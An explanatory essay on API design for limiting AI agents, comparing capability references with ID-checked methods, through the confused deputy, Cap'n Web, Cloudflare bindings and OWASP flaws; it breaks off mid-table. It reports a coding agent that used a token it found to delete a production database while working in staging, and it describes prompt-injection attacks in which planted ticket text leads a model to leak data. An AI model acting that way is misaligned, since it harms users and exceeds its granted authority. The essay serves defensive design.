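# Object References as Permissions and ID-Checked Methods: Two API Designs for Limiting AI Agents

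## Agents, identifiers and permissions

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as reading files, sending messages and paying refunds. The agent acts through an API (application programming interface), the set of operations that another system offers to programs. The API's designer decides how much the agent can do, including when something goes wrong with it.

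There are two broad ways to design an API that limits what an agent can do. The API can offer general methods that take an identifier, such as an invoice number. The code behind each of these ID-checked methods must check on every call whether the caller may use that object. Or the API can give the agent references to particular objects, where holding a reference is the permission to use the object. Security engineers call such a reference a capability, which here doesn't mean something a model is able to do. Both designs are decades older than language models, and most of the theory comes from operating systems and programming languages.

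### How a tool-using agent acts

A language model takes in text and produces text. Before a session starts, the developer adds a description of each available method to the model's input, giving its name, its arguments and what it does. The model calls a method by outputting the method's name and arguments in a fixed format. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, parses the call, executes it with whatever credentials the harness holds, and adds the result to the model's input as text. The model then produces another call or a final answer. Some harnesses run whole programs that the model writes instead of single calls, but the model still only produces text and the harness executes it.

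The model never touches the billing system. It writes "204", but could just as easily have written "205", and the harness makes the call. The company's instructions, the customer's message, the attachment and the result of the last call also all reach the model as text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from material to work on. Prompt injection exploits this by putting text in the data an agent reads to steer the agent's actions against its user's wishes. That text need not come from the customer, and can be in a forwarded email or a comment field that a stranger filled in.

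Developers can train models to ignore injected instructions and can filter what the models read. Both are worth doing, but they only make failures less frequent, and an attacker can keep trying different inputs. A limit in the API is ordinary code that runs the same way whatever the model has read. The useful design question is therefore which calls would succeed if an attacker dictated the model's output word for word. The answer also covers mistakes made without an attacker, such as the model writing the ID 240 instead of 204.

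### A support agent and one invoice

Suppose a company has 10,000 invoices and an agent that answers support tickets. A customer, Ada, complains about invoice 204, and company policy allows the agent to refund her up to $50.

| | Broad design | Reference design |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | `refund(invoice_id, amount)` | `invoice.refund(amount)` |
| What the agent chooses | an invoice number and an amount | an amount |
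| Where the permission comes from | the account the harness runs under | the reference `invoice`, which the harness supplies for Ada's ticket |
| Invoices a steered agent can reach | 10,000 | 1 |

The figure of 10,000 assumes that the harness calls `refund` under a service account (an account for a program, not a person) that may refund any invoice. This is the obvious setup, since the same agent will soon handle other customers' tickets. If the code caps refunds at $50 per invoice and checks nothing else, one steered session can pay out $500,000. If the session instead has only a reference to Ada's invoice, the same cap limits it to $50. The reference doesn't improve the agent's judgment, so Ada may still get $50 she isn't owed.

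A check inside `refund` that correctly ties each call to the ticket would also reduce the 10,000 to one. The designs differ in what happens when someone forgets a step. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) recommended "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system should start from no access and grant it explicitly. A mistake in granting access tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in excluding access tends to let it through, which normal use may never reveal. If the harness fails to supply Ada's invoice, the refund fails and Ada complains, but if a programmer leaves the check out of `refund`, every legitimate ticket still goes through.

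### Names, lists and ambient authority

An identifier is data that names an object and carries no permission. Anyone can know, guess or copy the number 204, so the system needs another way to decide who may use the object. Conventional systems do this in two steps, authentication and authorization. Authentication verifies who is making the request. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines authorization as granting access to a principal, which is the entity that can hold such grants, such as a user account. API programmers also use the word for checking, at the time of the call, that the grant exists. An access-control list is kept with the object and lists the principals that may access it.

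In the broad design, the harness authenticates as the support service, which is on the access-control list for invoice 204 and every other invoice. Because all sessions run as this one principal, the lists cannot be used to distinguish the session handling Ada's ticket from any other. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), argued that such coarseness results from how access-control lists work. A list has to refer to its subjects by name, and somebody has to keep the names up to date, which pushes designers toward subjects that rarely change, such as user accounts. They knew of no implementation that treated individual running processes as separate subjects. A company could open a new account for each ticket and list it on one invoice, but it would then have to do the bookkeeping that led designers to use coarse accounts.

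Ambient authority is permission that a program has because of the user it runs as, and that it exercises just by naming an object. Miller and colleagues compare it to a door that has no key and opens depending on who walks up to it. To open a file on Unix, for example, a program supplies a file name but no credential, and the call succeeds or fails depending on which user the program runs as. Similarly, an agent running under the service account can access invoice 7,431 just by naming it.

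A capability combines an object's name and the permission to use it, which an access-control list keeps separate. In *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) describes a reference as indivisibly naming an object, carrying permission to use it and providing the means of doing so. Saltzer and Schroeder's older glossary defines a capability more loosely, as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter's right to an object. A program shows that ticket alongside a name, whereas Miller's reference is itself the way to reach the object, which is the relevant sense for `invoice.refund(amount)`.

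The choice between names and references also limits how far anyone can cut an agent's powers. The principle of least authority holds that a component should be able to cause only the effects its task needs. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), illustrated this limit with two Unix commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the program receives two strings. To turn them into files, it must be able to open anything the user might name, so the least authority it can work with is all the user's authority over the file system. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files first and passes the program two open file descriptors. `cat` normally runs with all the user's authority too, but a system could remove the authority it doesn't need without breaking the command.

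The method `refund(invoice_id, amount)` has the same problem as `cp`. Its account needs permission to refund any invoice the agent might legitimately name, so an administrator can't restrict the account to one invoice without blocking the refund for the next ticket.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The best-known failure of this kind happened around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), called his account of it "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed. It goes like this:

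1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The staff wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they made the compiler write them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. The compiler's own code contained that name.
3. To let the compiler write there, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in its own directory.
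4. The company's billing information, (SYSX)BILL, was in that directory too. Some user came to know the name and supplied it as the file for debugging output.
5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. The operating system found the license and opened it. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing information, which was lost.

Every part worked as its programmers had specified. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. Making the compiler refuse file names in other directories would block users who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing names in SYSX might block users with legitimate access to files there, and the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the output code. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL would leave other sensitive files unprotected, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new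 one appeared. The output code was correct when written and became wrong when the staff later added the license for an unrelated purpose.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. The user lent it their own access by running it, and the license gave it access to SYSX. The compiler had no way to indicate which authority it meant to use for a given file. This made it a confused deputy, a program that has legitimate permissions but is led by someone else's input to use them for that person's ends.

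The underlying problem was that the compiler got the file's name and the permission to write to it separately. The name was a string from the user, and the permission came from the license the staff had granted. The two were combined only when the compiler opened the file, and nothing there recorded that they had come from different parties. Retellings tend to blur this separation. Miller and colleagues, who say in a footnote that they are simplifying, have the staff grant the compiler access to the billing file itself. In Hardy's version, nobody meant the compiler to write to that file, but it could because its license covered the directory the file was in.

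Tymshare first tried to patch the separation with a new system call that let the compiler "switch hats" by stating whether it was acting under its license or under the user's access. A request to open the billing file under the user's access would then correctly fail. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and other things besides files needed protecting. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, he needed fourteen boolean operators.

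With capabilities, the staff give the compiler a reference to the statistics file, and the user passes it a reference to the file for debugging output. The compiler writes statistics through the first reference and debugging output through the second, without using file names. A user without access to the billing file has no reference to it to pass to the compiler.

The support agent running under a service account is in almost the same position as the compiler. The invoice number comes from the ticket, the permission comes from the company, and `refund` combines them. The compiler copied the name mechanically, whereas a model may refuse a suspicious request. That makes the attack less reliable, but the agent still has permission to refund all 10,000 invoices.

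### Permission and authority

It is tempting to measure an agent's power by listing the methods and objects it can use. Miller shows why such a list can mislead. Permission is what a component may do directly to the objects it has access to. Authority is what it can bring about, directly or through other components. In his example Alice may write to a Unix system's password file and Bob may not. But Bob may send messages to Alice, and Alice writes whatever text Bob asks for. Bob has no permission to write the file and has the authority to write it anyway, with nobody breaking a rule. (The phrase "ambient authority" is looser. What the service account provides is, in these terms, a permission.)

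Suppose the support agent holds only the reference to Ada's invoice and a method for posting to the finance team's queue, where a second program pays any refund a message requests. An audit of the agent's refund permissions would find only Ada's invoice, but the agent has authority over all 10,000 because it can request a refund on any of them through the queue. Miller remarks that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege could mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. This agent might satisfy least permission, but it falls far short of least authority.

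An auditor can easily check current permissions, but this misses Bob's route through Alice. Calculating the exact authority is intractable because it depends on how every program along the way will behave, so the auditor has to overestimate it. The crude method is to assume that every component will do anything its permissions allow for anyone who can reach it, and to follow the connections. An auditor using this method never approves a dangerous arrangement but rejects many harmless ones. A tighter estimate takes into account the known behaviour of some components. If the finance program's code pays only the invoice attached to the original ticket, the agent's reach drops from 10,000 back to one. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and their bounds, using a small object-oriented calculus.

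The tighter estimate is only as reliable as the auditor's knowledge of the code. Nobody can establish from a language model's weights which calls it will never emit, so it is sensible to assume that the model could emit any call, and to rely on expected behaviour only for the ordinary programs around it.

These ideas developed over about forty years. In *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of his history of capability machines, Henry Levy credits Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT with introducing the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for a hypothetical operating-system supervisor, though some earlier machines had used similar addressing. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder analysed capability systems alongside access-control lists and set out eight design principles, including least privilege. Hardy published the compiler story in 1988 while working at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating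 system used capabilities throughout, so he had a commercial interest in promoting them. Miller's 2006 dissertation combined the earlier work under the name object-capability model, a design in which code can affect an object only by holding a reference to it and can obtain references only in a few defined ways. He points out that by 1973 several people had noticed that the objects of programming languages and the capabilities of operating systems were much the same thing.

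## How an object reference carries its own permission

A reference works as a permission only if code can't get one in uncontrolled ways. Miller's *Robust Composition* therefore allows an object (here including any running piece of code) to get a reference to another object in only four ways.

### Four ways to get a reference

In the refund example, suppose the billing service has an object for each invoice, and the harness creates a session object for each ticket.

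- Initial conditions: some objects already hold references when the system starts. The company's engineers start the harness with a reference to the billing service, through which it can get any invoice.
- Parenthood: an object that creates another gets the only reference to it. When Ada's ticket arrives, the harness creates a session for the agent, and at that moment nothing else can reach the session.
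- Endowment: the creator can give the new object any of the references it holds itself. The harness gives the session a reference to invoice 204 and keeps the billing service to itself.
- Introduction: an object that holds references to two others can send one of them a message containing a reference to the other. If Ada was also overcharged on invoice 318, the harness can send the session a reference to that invoice. A return value counts as a message, so the agent can also receive references as the results of its calls.

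The agent can therefore only get a new reference through a chain of existing ones. Writing "205" doesn't give it a reference, because 205 is a number and none of the four rules turns a number into a reference. This is true whatever the code in the session does, which helps when a language model is choosing the calls.

The rules don't stop programs from granting too much access. Suppose the harness also gave the session a reference to the billing service, whose `getInvoice(id)` method returned a reference to any invoice, given its number. The agent could then collect references to all 10,000 invoices by introduction without breaking any rule, and its access would be as broad as with `refund(invoice_id, amount)`.

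### What makes a reference unforgeable

A reference is unforgeable if code can't create a working one from data, such as a number it has guessed or copied. How a system prevents forgery depends on what separates the code from the objects it might reach.

Inside a single program, the programming language has to ensure that code can use only the references it has been given. At the machine level, a reference is a memory address, which is a number. C lets a program treat any integer as an address, so C code can try to reach anything in its process's memory. Memory-safe languages such as Java and JavaScript prevent this, but memory safety isn't enough. Java code can import the class `java.io.File` and open files by name, which brings back the ambient authority of the Unix `cp` command. Java's reflection features, which let a program inspect the internals of objects, can also expose references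 that an object holds privately. If Ada's invoice object keeps a reference to the billing database in a private field, code that can read private fields can get at the other 9,999 invoices. Joe-E and Caja, restricted versions of Java and JavaScript, block such access.

An operating system can't rely on the programming language, because a process may run any machine code, so it keeps the real references in its own memory. When a Unix process opens a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) adds an entry to a table for that process and returns the entry's position, a small integer called a file descriptor. If the process later tries to write to descriptor 3, the kernel looks up entry 3 in that process's table. The process can also try 4, but the call fails if that entry is empty. A process can send a descriptor to another process through a local socket. Because the number alone wouldn't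 give the recipient access to the file, the kernel adds an entry to the recipient's table, often at a different position.

Unix processes can still open files by name, so descriptors don't confine them. Capsicum, a security framework in FreeBSD, adds a mode in which a process can't use file paths or other system-wide names. Once a process enters this mode, it can't leave. It can use the descriptors it already holds, accept descriptors from other processes, and open files inside a directory for which it has a descriptor.

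Two machines on a network share neither a language runtime nor a kernel, so they need another way to prevent forged references. One solution is for the server to keep a table for each connection and let the client refer to entries by number. The connection needs protection, because anyone who can insert messages into it can use its table, and anyone who can replay a recorded message can repeat a refund. The specification of Syndicate, a protocol that passes references between machines, therefore requires its transport to provide confidentiality, integrity and resistance to replay. The other solution is to make the reference a long secret string that works over any connection and that nobody can realistically guess.

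### Cap'n Web, message by message

Cap'n Web, a JavaScript library for remote procedure calls (RPC), uses connection tables. RPC lets a program call a function on another machine much as if it were local. Kenton Varda designed the library at Cloudflare, which hosts websites and code on its own global network. Cloudflare's announcement, *Cap'n Web* (2025), describes it as an object-capability protocol and as still experimental.

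Each end of a connection keeps an export table of the objects it has exposed to the other end and an import table of the references it has received, so the server's exports are the client's imports. At the start, each export table has one entry, number zero, for that side's main interface. A server typically puts its public API there, while a client usually exports an empty interface.

Suppose the billing server's main interface has a method `openTicket(key)`, which checks a secret key and returns an object for one ticket. That object has a method `getInvoice()`, which returns the invoice attached to the ticket. A refund for Ada could then take these messages:

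| Message | From | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `["push", ["pipeline", 0, "openTicket", ["k7f..."]]]` | client | The server calls `openTicket` on export 0 and stores the resulting ticket object as export 1. |
| `["push", ["pipeline", 1, "getInvoice", []]]` | client | The server calls `getInvoice` on export 1 and stores the invoice as export 2. |
| `["push", ["pipeline", 2, "refund", [50]]]` | client | The server calls `refund` on export 2 and stores the outcome as export 3. |
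| `["pull", 3]` | client | The client asks the server to send the value of export 3. |
| `["resolve", 3, "refunded"]` | server | The server sends it. |

A "pipeline" expression refers to a table entry and, in these messages, to a method to call on it with a list of arguments. When one side receives a "push", it evaluates the expression in it and stores the result in its export table under the next positive number. The client can determine each number by counting its own pushes, before the server has done anything, so it can send the first four messages together and wait only once for a reply. Retrieving a result takes a separate "pull" because the client often only needs to use the result in the next call. Here the client never receives the contents of the ticket object or the invoice, or the number of Ada's invoice, 204.

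Exports also get negative numbers. When either side sends a message that contains objects or functions, it adds them to its own export table, numbering these items -1, -2 and so on. For example, the harness could pass the billing server a function that asks a human to approve a refund, and the server could call that function over the same connection.

The reference numbers sent over the connection are small, consecutive and predictable. This is safe because they refer only to objects that this connection has been given. If the client sends 2, it gets Ada's invoice, which it was already allowed to use. If it sends 7, the call fails because there is no such entry. On another connection, 2 refers to a different object. Predictable invoice numbers would be alarming because an invoice number can refer to any invoice the company has. Cap'n Web also never reuses a number during a connection, so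 an old number can't come to refer to a new object, as an old file descriptor can.

A client might instead try to describe an invoice object and have the server build it. Cap'n Web sends plain data by value, meaning that the recipient gets a copy, but it can send objects of an application's own classes only by reference. In a mailing-list thread begun by Nagra (2025), *capnweb*, Varda called app-defined by-value types "a pretty big security footgun" and pointed to the vulnerabilities that Java's serialization has produced. The restriction also helps prevent forgery, because a client could write its own invoice object if the server rebuilt working ones from whatever bytes the client sent.

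Varda based Cap'n Web loosely on his earlier Cap'n Proto, which he based on a protocol called CapTP. Cap'n Proto keeps four tables at each end of a connection, with separate tables for calls in progress and for references. Cap'n Web instead treats a call as a reference to a result that may not exist yet.

This protection depends on who can send messages over the connection. The code repository's README, also titled *Cap'n Web*, warns developers not to use a browser window directly as the message channel, because anyone can post messages to a window and the library doesn't check who sent them.

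### Checking once with authenticate()

The method `openTicket` follows a pattern that Cloudflare recommends under the name `authenticate()`. The client presents a credential once, the server checks it, and the result of the check is an object. A simplified server for the refund example might look like this:

```js
class BillingApi extends RpcTarget {
  async openTicket(key) {
    const ticket = await checkKey(key);  // throws an error if invalid
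    return new TicketSession(ticket);
  }
}

class TicketSession extends RpcTarget {
  #ticket;
  constructor(ticket) { super(); this.#ticket = ticket; }
  getInvoice() { return new RefundableInvoice(this.#ticket, 50); }
}
```

`RpcTarget` marks classes whose objects the library passes by reference. `getInvoice` doesn't check who is calling, and doesn't need to, because a client can call it only on a `TicketSession`, which it can get only from `openTicket`. Any method added to the class later automatically gets the same protection. Cloudflare notes that in most RPC systems every function is at the top level and anyone can call it, so the client must send its key with every call and the server must check it every time.

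The client can send calls on the session before the server has finished checking the key, as in the table above. This doesn't let the client bypass the check, because the server runs those calls on the object that `openTicket` returns. If `openTicket` throws an error, there is no object to run them on, so they fail too.

Another reason for the pattern is that browsers let any website open a WebSocket, a long-lived two-way connection, to any server, but don't let the page set its own headers on the request. If the server relied on cookies, a malicious site could open a connection from Ada's browser, and the browser would attach her cookies, making it a confused deputy. Requiring the client to pass a credential to `authenticate()` prevents this, because the malicious site doesn't have the credential.

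`openTicket` checks the ticket key only once, so if the company cancels the key a minute after the method returns, the session object keeps working until the connection closes or the server disables the object. A method that checked the key on every call would reject the next call. The session object must also grant only narrow access. Cloudflare's example returns a session for everything a user may do. If the support service did the same, nobody could forge the session, but it would still give access to every invoice.

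### What the protocol leaves to the programmer

Cap'n Web restricts which objects a client can call, but the programmer decides what those objects' methods do and can easily slip back into passing identifiers. Cloudflare's announcement includes an example of this. The client authenticates, gets a list of the user's friends, and fetches each friend's picture with `api.getUserPhoto(friend.id)`. `api` is export zero, which every client gets on connecting. Any client can therefore call `getUserPhoto` with any ID, even without authenticating, and only code inside the method could stop it.

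That may be fine for profile pictures. The *Cap'n Web* README has a similar example, a profile lookup method that, according to a comment, doesn't require authentication. But a programmer who copied the style for refunds would write `api.refund(invoice.id, 50)`, and the protocol would transmit that call too. To use references throughout, the server would return friend objects with their own method, and the client would call `friend.getPhoto()`.

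A class can also expose more than its author intended. When a program sends a reference to an `RpcTarget` object, the recipient can call every method of the object's class except those whose names begin with `#`, which JavaScript itself keeps private. According to the README, marking a method `private` in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types, doesn't hide it, because the compiler removes such annotations before the code runs. The agent could therefore call a `private` method named `refundWithoutLimit` on Ada's invoice.

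References can also leak from the client to the server. Cap'n Web's `map()` function records a series of calls and sends them to the server, which applies them to each item in a list. Any references that the calls use go to the server too, and the README warns that a malicious server can use them for anything. Sending these references is an introduction in the model's terms, even though a programmer might think of `map()` as a way to save time on the network.

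Type erasure also affects arguments. When Cloudflare announced the library, nothing checked at run time that a client's values matched the declared types, so a method declared to take a string might receive an object. The README gives the example of MongoDB, a database whose queries use specially named properties. If a server puts a client's value straight into a query, a malicious client can send an object with such properties and change what the query does.

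A separate package has since addressed this. According to its documentation, reproduced on Pkg Stats' *capnweb-validate*, a programmer adds the marker `@validateRpc()` to a class, and a build tool generates run-time checks from the TypeScript types. If the build tool hasn't run, the marker causes an error rather than silently leaving the server unprotected. If the programmer also names an interface in the marker, the server rejects calls to public methods outside it. Overloaded methods, which have several alternative signatures, still pass through unchecked with a warning, and so do values whose type the programmer has left open.

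Type checks do little to enforce permissions. The check for `refund(amount: number)` would reject the word "fifty" but accept 5,000 or -50. The check for `getUserPhoto(id: string)` would confirm only that the ID is a string, which is true of every user's ID. The invoice object's code has to enforce the $50 limit and count earlier refunds toward it. Permission to call `refund` also lets a client call it a thousand times, and pipelining lets the client send all those calls at once. The README recommends rate limits for resource-intensive operations.

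### Bindings: naming and granting in one step

A program's first references also have to come from somewhere, which is the rule of initial conditions. On most cloud platforms, an engineer who wants to connect a program to a database must first put the database's name into the program's configuration, usually along with a secret key, and then configure the database to accept the program. In a 2024 post about its Workers platform, which runs customers' code, Cloudflare argued that developers think about the first step and forget the second until something breaks in production. Many then give up and let all of their services reach each other.

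Cloudflare Workers uses the same object to identify a resource and to grant access to it. When a developer deploys a program (a Worker), its configuration can include a binding, which attaches a name such as `MY_KV` to a particular resource, here a key-value store. The running code calls `get()` on the object at `env.MY_KV` without supplying an access key or an address for the store. Because the binding already identifies the store, the platform can grant access through it. A Worker without the binding has no access. Cloudflare made this argument while promoting its own product and gave no measurements of how many errors the approach prevents, but a reader can check the argument against the design.

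The developer still specifies the store by a public ID, and the deployment system checks that the store belongs to the same account and that the developer may deploy there. The platform does this check once, at deployment, when no customer's message is involved.

Bindings block a common attack called server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to internal services that only the server can reach. In Cloudflare's example, a social media site lets users set an avatar by entering the web address of a picture, which the site's server then fetches. A user enters `https://auth-service.internal/status`, and the server fetches a page from the internal login service and saves it as the avatar, which the user downloads. As with Hardy's compiler, the user supplied only a name, and the server had permission to use it because it was on the internal network.

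With bindings, no address leads to the login service. Code can reach it only through `env.AUTH_SERVICE.fetch()`, which sends every request there regardless of the host name in it. The general function `fetch()` reaches only the public Internet. An attacker can choose the address but can't make the code use a different binding. This protects only the choice of service, so if the code built a request to the login service from a user's text, the user could still influence the contents of the request.

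Cloudflare stated several limits in the same post:

- The protection failed for Workers that run in front of a customer's own web server, known as the origin server. For addresses in the customer's own domain, `fetch()` went straight to the origin and bypassed most of Cloudflare's usual processing. Cloudflare planned to replace this behaviour with an explicit binding for the origin. Its documentation has since listed an optional setting, `global_fetch_strictly_public`, which sends such requests through the same front door as requests from the Internet. A Worker without the setting still has the problem.
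- A Worker couldn't pass a binding to another Worker, so Cloudflare said that bindings weren't yet full object capabilities. This has partly changed. According to the *Cap'n Web* README, programs can send bindings to other Workers over Cap'n Web, along with references to Durable Objects, which are Worker instances with their own storage. The README doesn't mention key-value stores in this list, but a Worker can put one behind an object of its own and pass a reference to that.
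- Requests from Workers carry a header, `CF-Worker`, which identifies the domain that owns the Worker. Cloudflare warned against granting access on the strength of this header, since that would bring SSRF back. An attacker who controlled the address would get a request with the right header attached. This follows from how the header works, so there is no reason to expect it to have changed.

In September 2025, Varda wrote in Nagra's thread that Cloudflare was about to pitch the capability-based design of Workers as the correct way to sandbox AI. Cloudflare later did so with a product called Dynamic Workers.

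### Table entries and bearer tokens

Cloudflare explains that the binding for a key-value store contains the store's encryption key, but the Worker's code can't read it. So the code can use the store but can't reveal the key, even if a developer logs the whole configuration. An ordinary API key is a bearer token, a string that gives its permission to anyone who presents it. If it gets into a log, everyone who can read the log can use it, and Cloudflare points out that there is probably no practical way to tell that this has happened.

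The Cap'n Web exchange above uses both kinds of reference. The ticket key `k7f...` is a bearer token, and the 2 that stands for Ada's invoice is a table entry.

| | Table entry (`2`) | Bearer token (`k7f...`) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | whoever is at the other end of that connection | anyone who has the string |
| If a stranger reads it in a log | useless to them | they can open the ticket |
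| Must it be hard to guess? | no | yes |
| When the connection closes | it stops working | it works until it expires or someone cancels it |

The last row shows why systems keep using tokens. In Cap'n Web's batch mode, which packs several calls into a single web request, every reference breaks when the batch ends. An agent that waits two days for Ada's reply can't keep a table entry on such a connection, so something has to store a credential and open the ticket again.

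Bearer tokens also spread more easily than table entries, because any channel that carries text can carry the token and its permission. A permission held as a table entry spreads only when a program sends the reference over a connection that supports references and the software adds an entry at the far end. Even then, Cap'n Web currently routes the recipient's calls back through the program that passed the reference on. This difference affects confinement, which means keeping a permission within a chosen group of programs. Miller and colleagues list the claim that capability systems cannot enforce confinement as one of three myths, but it is close to true for bearer tokens.

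If the ticket key is in the model's input, an injected instruction can get the model to put the key in a reply to a customer or in a web address, and whoever receives it can open the ticket from their own machine. If the harness keeps the key and shows the model only the digit 2 in its place, the same instruction can leak only that digit.

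## How a method checks an identifier, and how the check fails

An invoice number doesn't grant permission to use the invoice, so a method that accepts one must check on every call whether the caller has that permission. The reference design checks this once, when it creates the reference. In the broad design, the check is usually a line or two inside each method, alongside unrelated code.

### One refund, step by step

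A correct version of `refund` for the support agent might look like this:

```js
async function refund(request) {
  const session = await authenticate(request.credential);    // 1
  const { invoiceId, amount } = parseRefund(request.args);   // 2
  const invoice = await db.getInvoice(invoiceId);            // 3
  if (invoice.id !== session.ticket.invoiceId) throw new Error("forbidden");  // 4
  if (invoice.refunded + amount > 50) throw new Error("over limit");
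  await payments.send(invoice, amount);                      // 5
}
```

1. Authentication: the service verifies the harness's credential and finds the session it belongs to, whose record includes Ada's ticket.
2. Parsing: the service turns the model's text into an invoice number and a positive amount, and rejects anything else. "Ada's invoice" fails here, but 205 doesn't.
3. Lookup: the service loads the invoice from the database. Its own database account can read all 10,000 invoices, so looking up 205 would work too.
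4. Decision: the service compares the invoice with the one on the ticket, and the total refunded with the $50 limit.
5. Action: the service sends the money and records the refund. (The invoice could change between steps 4 and 5, which is a separate problem.)

The decision is reliable only if the facts it uses are reliable. Here the ticket comes from the session, which the model can't write to. If `refund` took a ticket number as a third argument, an injected instruction could supply somebody else's ticket number and the invoice on that ticket. The two would match, and the service would pay. The credential also has to identify the session. If all sessions share one service account, the service has no ticket to compare with in step 4.

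### No check on the object

If a programmer leaves out the first line of step 4, the method has a flaw known as broken object level authorization. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security flaws, puts it first in its 2023 list of API risks. In *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10*, the IT auditors' association ISACA calls it the most common and damaging API vulnerability.

An attacker exploits this flaw by changing an ID in a request. OWASP's *API1:2023 Broken Object Level Authorization* (2023) rates the attack as easy and notes that the server's response usually shows whether it worked. The flaw is common because servers typically don't fully track what each client is doing, and use the IDs the client sends to decide which objects to access. OWASP (2023) recommends a laborious fix, in which programmers consider a check in every function that uses an ID from the user to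 reach data.

Replacing 204 with a long random ID makes guessing harder, but OWASP considers random IDs vulnerable to the same attack. They help even less with an agent, which sees IDs in search results, emails and earlier tickets. An attacker who wants a refund on their own invoice already knows its ID and can put it in the ticket.

Missing ID checks that used to be harmless can also become a problem when agents call a method. An internal refund page might send only the ID of the invoice on the employee's screen, and employees rarely edit web requests by hand. If the company gives an agent the same method, the model chooses the ID, and a stranger's message it has just read can influence that choice.

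Mistakes that could expose other customers' data have already occurred in software built for agents. On 1 May 2025, Asana, which makes project-management software, launched a server that let AI systems work with customers' projects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to other software. On 4 June it found a bug that could have shown users data from other organisations, and took the server offline. UpGuard (2025) reports no indication that anyone viewed such data. The company statements it quotes don't describe the coding error, so it could have been a missing check or something else, such as a shared cache.

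### A check on the wrong account

A method can also have a check that never refuses. Suppose step 4 reads:

```js
if (!invoice.allowedAccounts.includes(session.account)) throw new Error("forbidden");
```

`session.account` is the support service, which is on the list for every invoice. A reviewer looking for missing checks will see that the method has one, and a test that calls the method from the marketing department's account will correctly get a refusal. But when the support agent asks to refund invoice 7,431 while handling Ada's ticket, the check passes.

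*19th June 2025* (Willison, 2025) describes a demonstration of this problem on Atlassian's MCP server. Researchers at Cato, a security company, submitted a malicious support ticket as an outside user. When an employee used an AI feature on the ticket, the model followed the instructions in it with the employee's permissions, and could copy internal data into the ticket for the outside user to read. A check on the employee's account wouldn't have stopped this, because the employee was allowed to see the data, even though the outside user who wrote the instructions was not.

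If the method checked Ada's account instead of the support service's, the agent couldn't refund other customers, but it couldn't refund Ada either, because she isn't allowed to issue refunds. The support service's account can refund anyone. The company wants to allow a refund on the invoice attached to this ticket, and neither account has a permission that specific, so the check has to use the ticket as well.

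### A safeguard on one path but not another

A company may protect one route to an operation and forget another. For example, `refund` could be correct while `refundBatch`, written a year later, skips step 4. A similar gap contributed to a well-documented accident on 24 April 2026.

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies and kept its database with Railway, a cloud provider. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how a coding agent deleted that database. The agent, the editor Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It found a Railway access token in an unrelated file and sent `volumeDelete` with the ID of the production volume.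 Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups, and that the newest backup he could restore was three months old.

Railway confirmed and explained the deletion in Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, and the API handled it as it would a request from a deployment script. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, and the account's owner was allowed to delete the volume, so the API accepted the request. The request did not indicate that the agent was supposed to be working on staging. The volume's ID started with `3d2c42fb-` and was not a small number that someone could guess, but the agent already had it.

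The mistake was much worse because `volumeDelete` took effect at once, whereas customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway's staff already knew about this difference. Another customer had lost a database volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard.

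Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be limited. Crane created his token to manage domain names and says he had no warning that it could also delete volumes. He claims that every Railway token is "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single project or environment, though he admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. His list is specific enough that Crane's claim looks too strong. A token limited to staging should not have been able to delete a production volume. But these narrower tokens only limit where a token works. Apart from the permissions for third-party apps, Abdelwahab describes no way to limit a token to one kind of operation, so Crane apparently couldn't have made the token he wanted, one that could only manage domains.

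When asked for an explanation afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, as TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* also reported. This is weak evidence of why it made the call, because the model generated the explanation in reply to a question and wasn't reading from a log.

Railway recovered the data within days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway also made volumes deleted through its API recoverable for 48 hours, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). This gives people time to notice a mistake, but the same token could still delete the same volume. If the agent had held only a reference to the staging volume, it couldn't have deleted the production one, unless someone had left a token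 for the whole account in a file it could read.

### A check on the tool's name but not its arguments

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that describes the tools to the model and runs the calls the model produces. The framework receives every call before running it, so it is a natural place for a check. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three frameworks in June 2026: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments.

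The audit covered only whether, after the model produces a call, the framework by default checks that the particular values in it are permitted and refuses the call if the check fails. Mellafe Zuvic read public source code at fixed commits (saved versions), so anyone can read the same lines.

| Framework | Versions audited | What it limits by default | What it passes on without authorizing |
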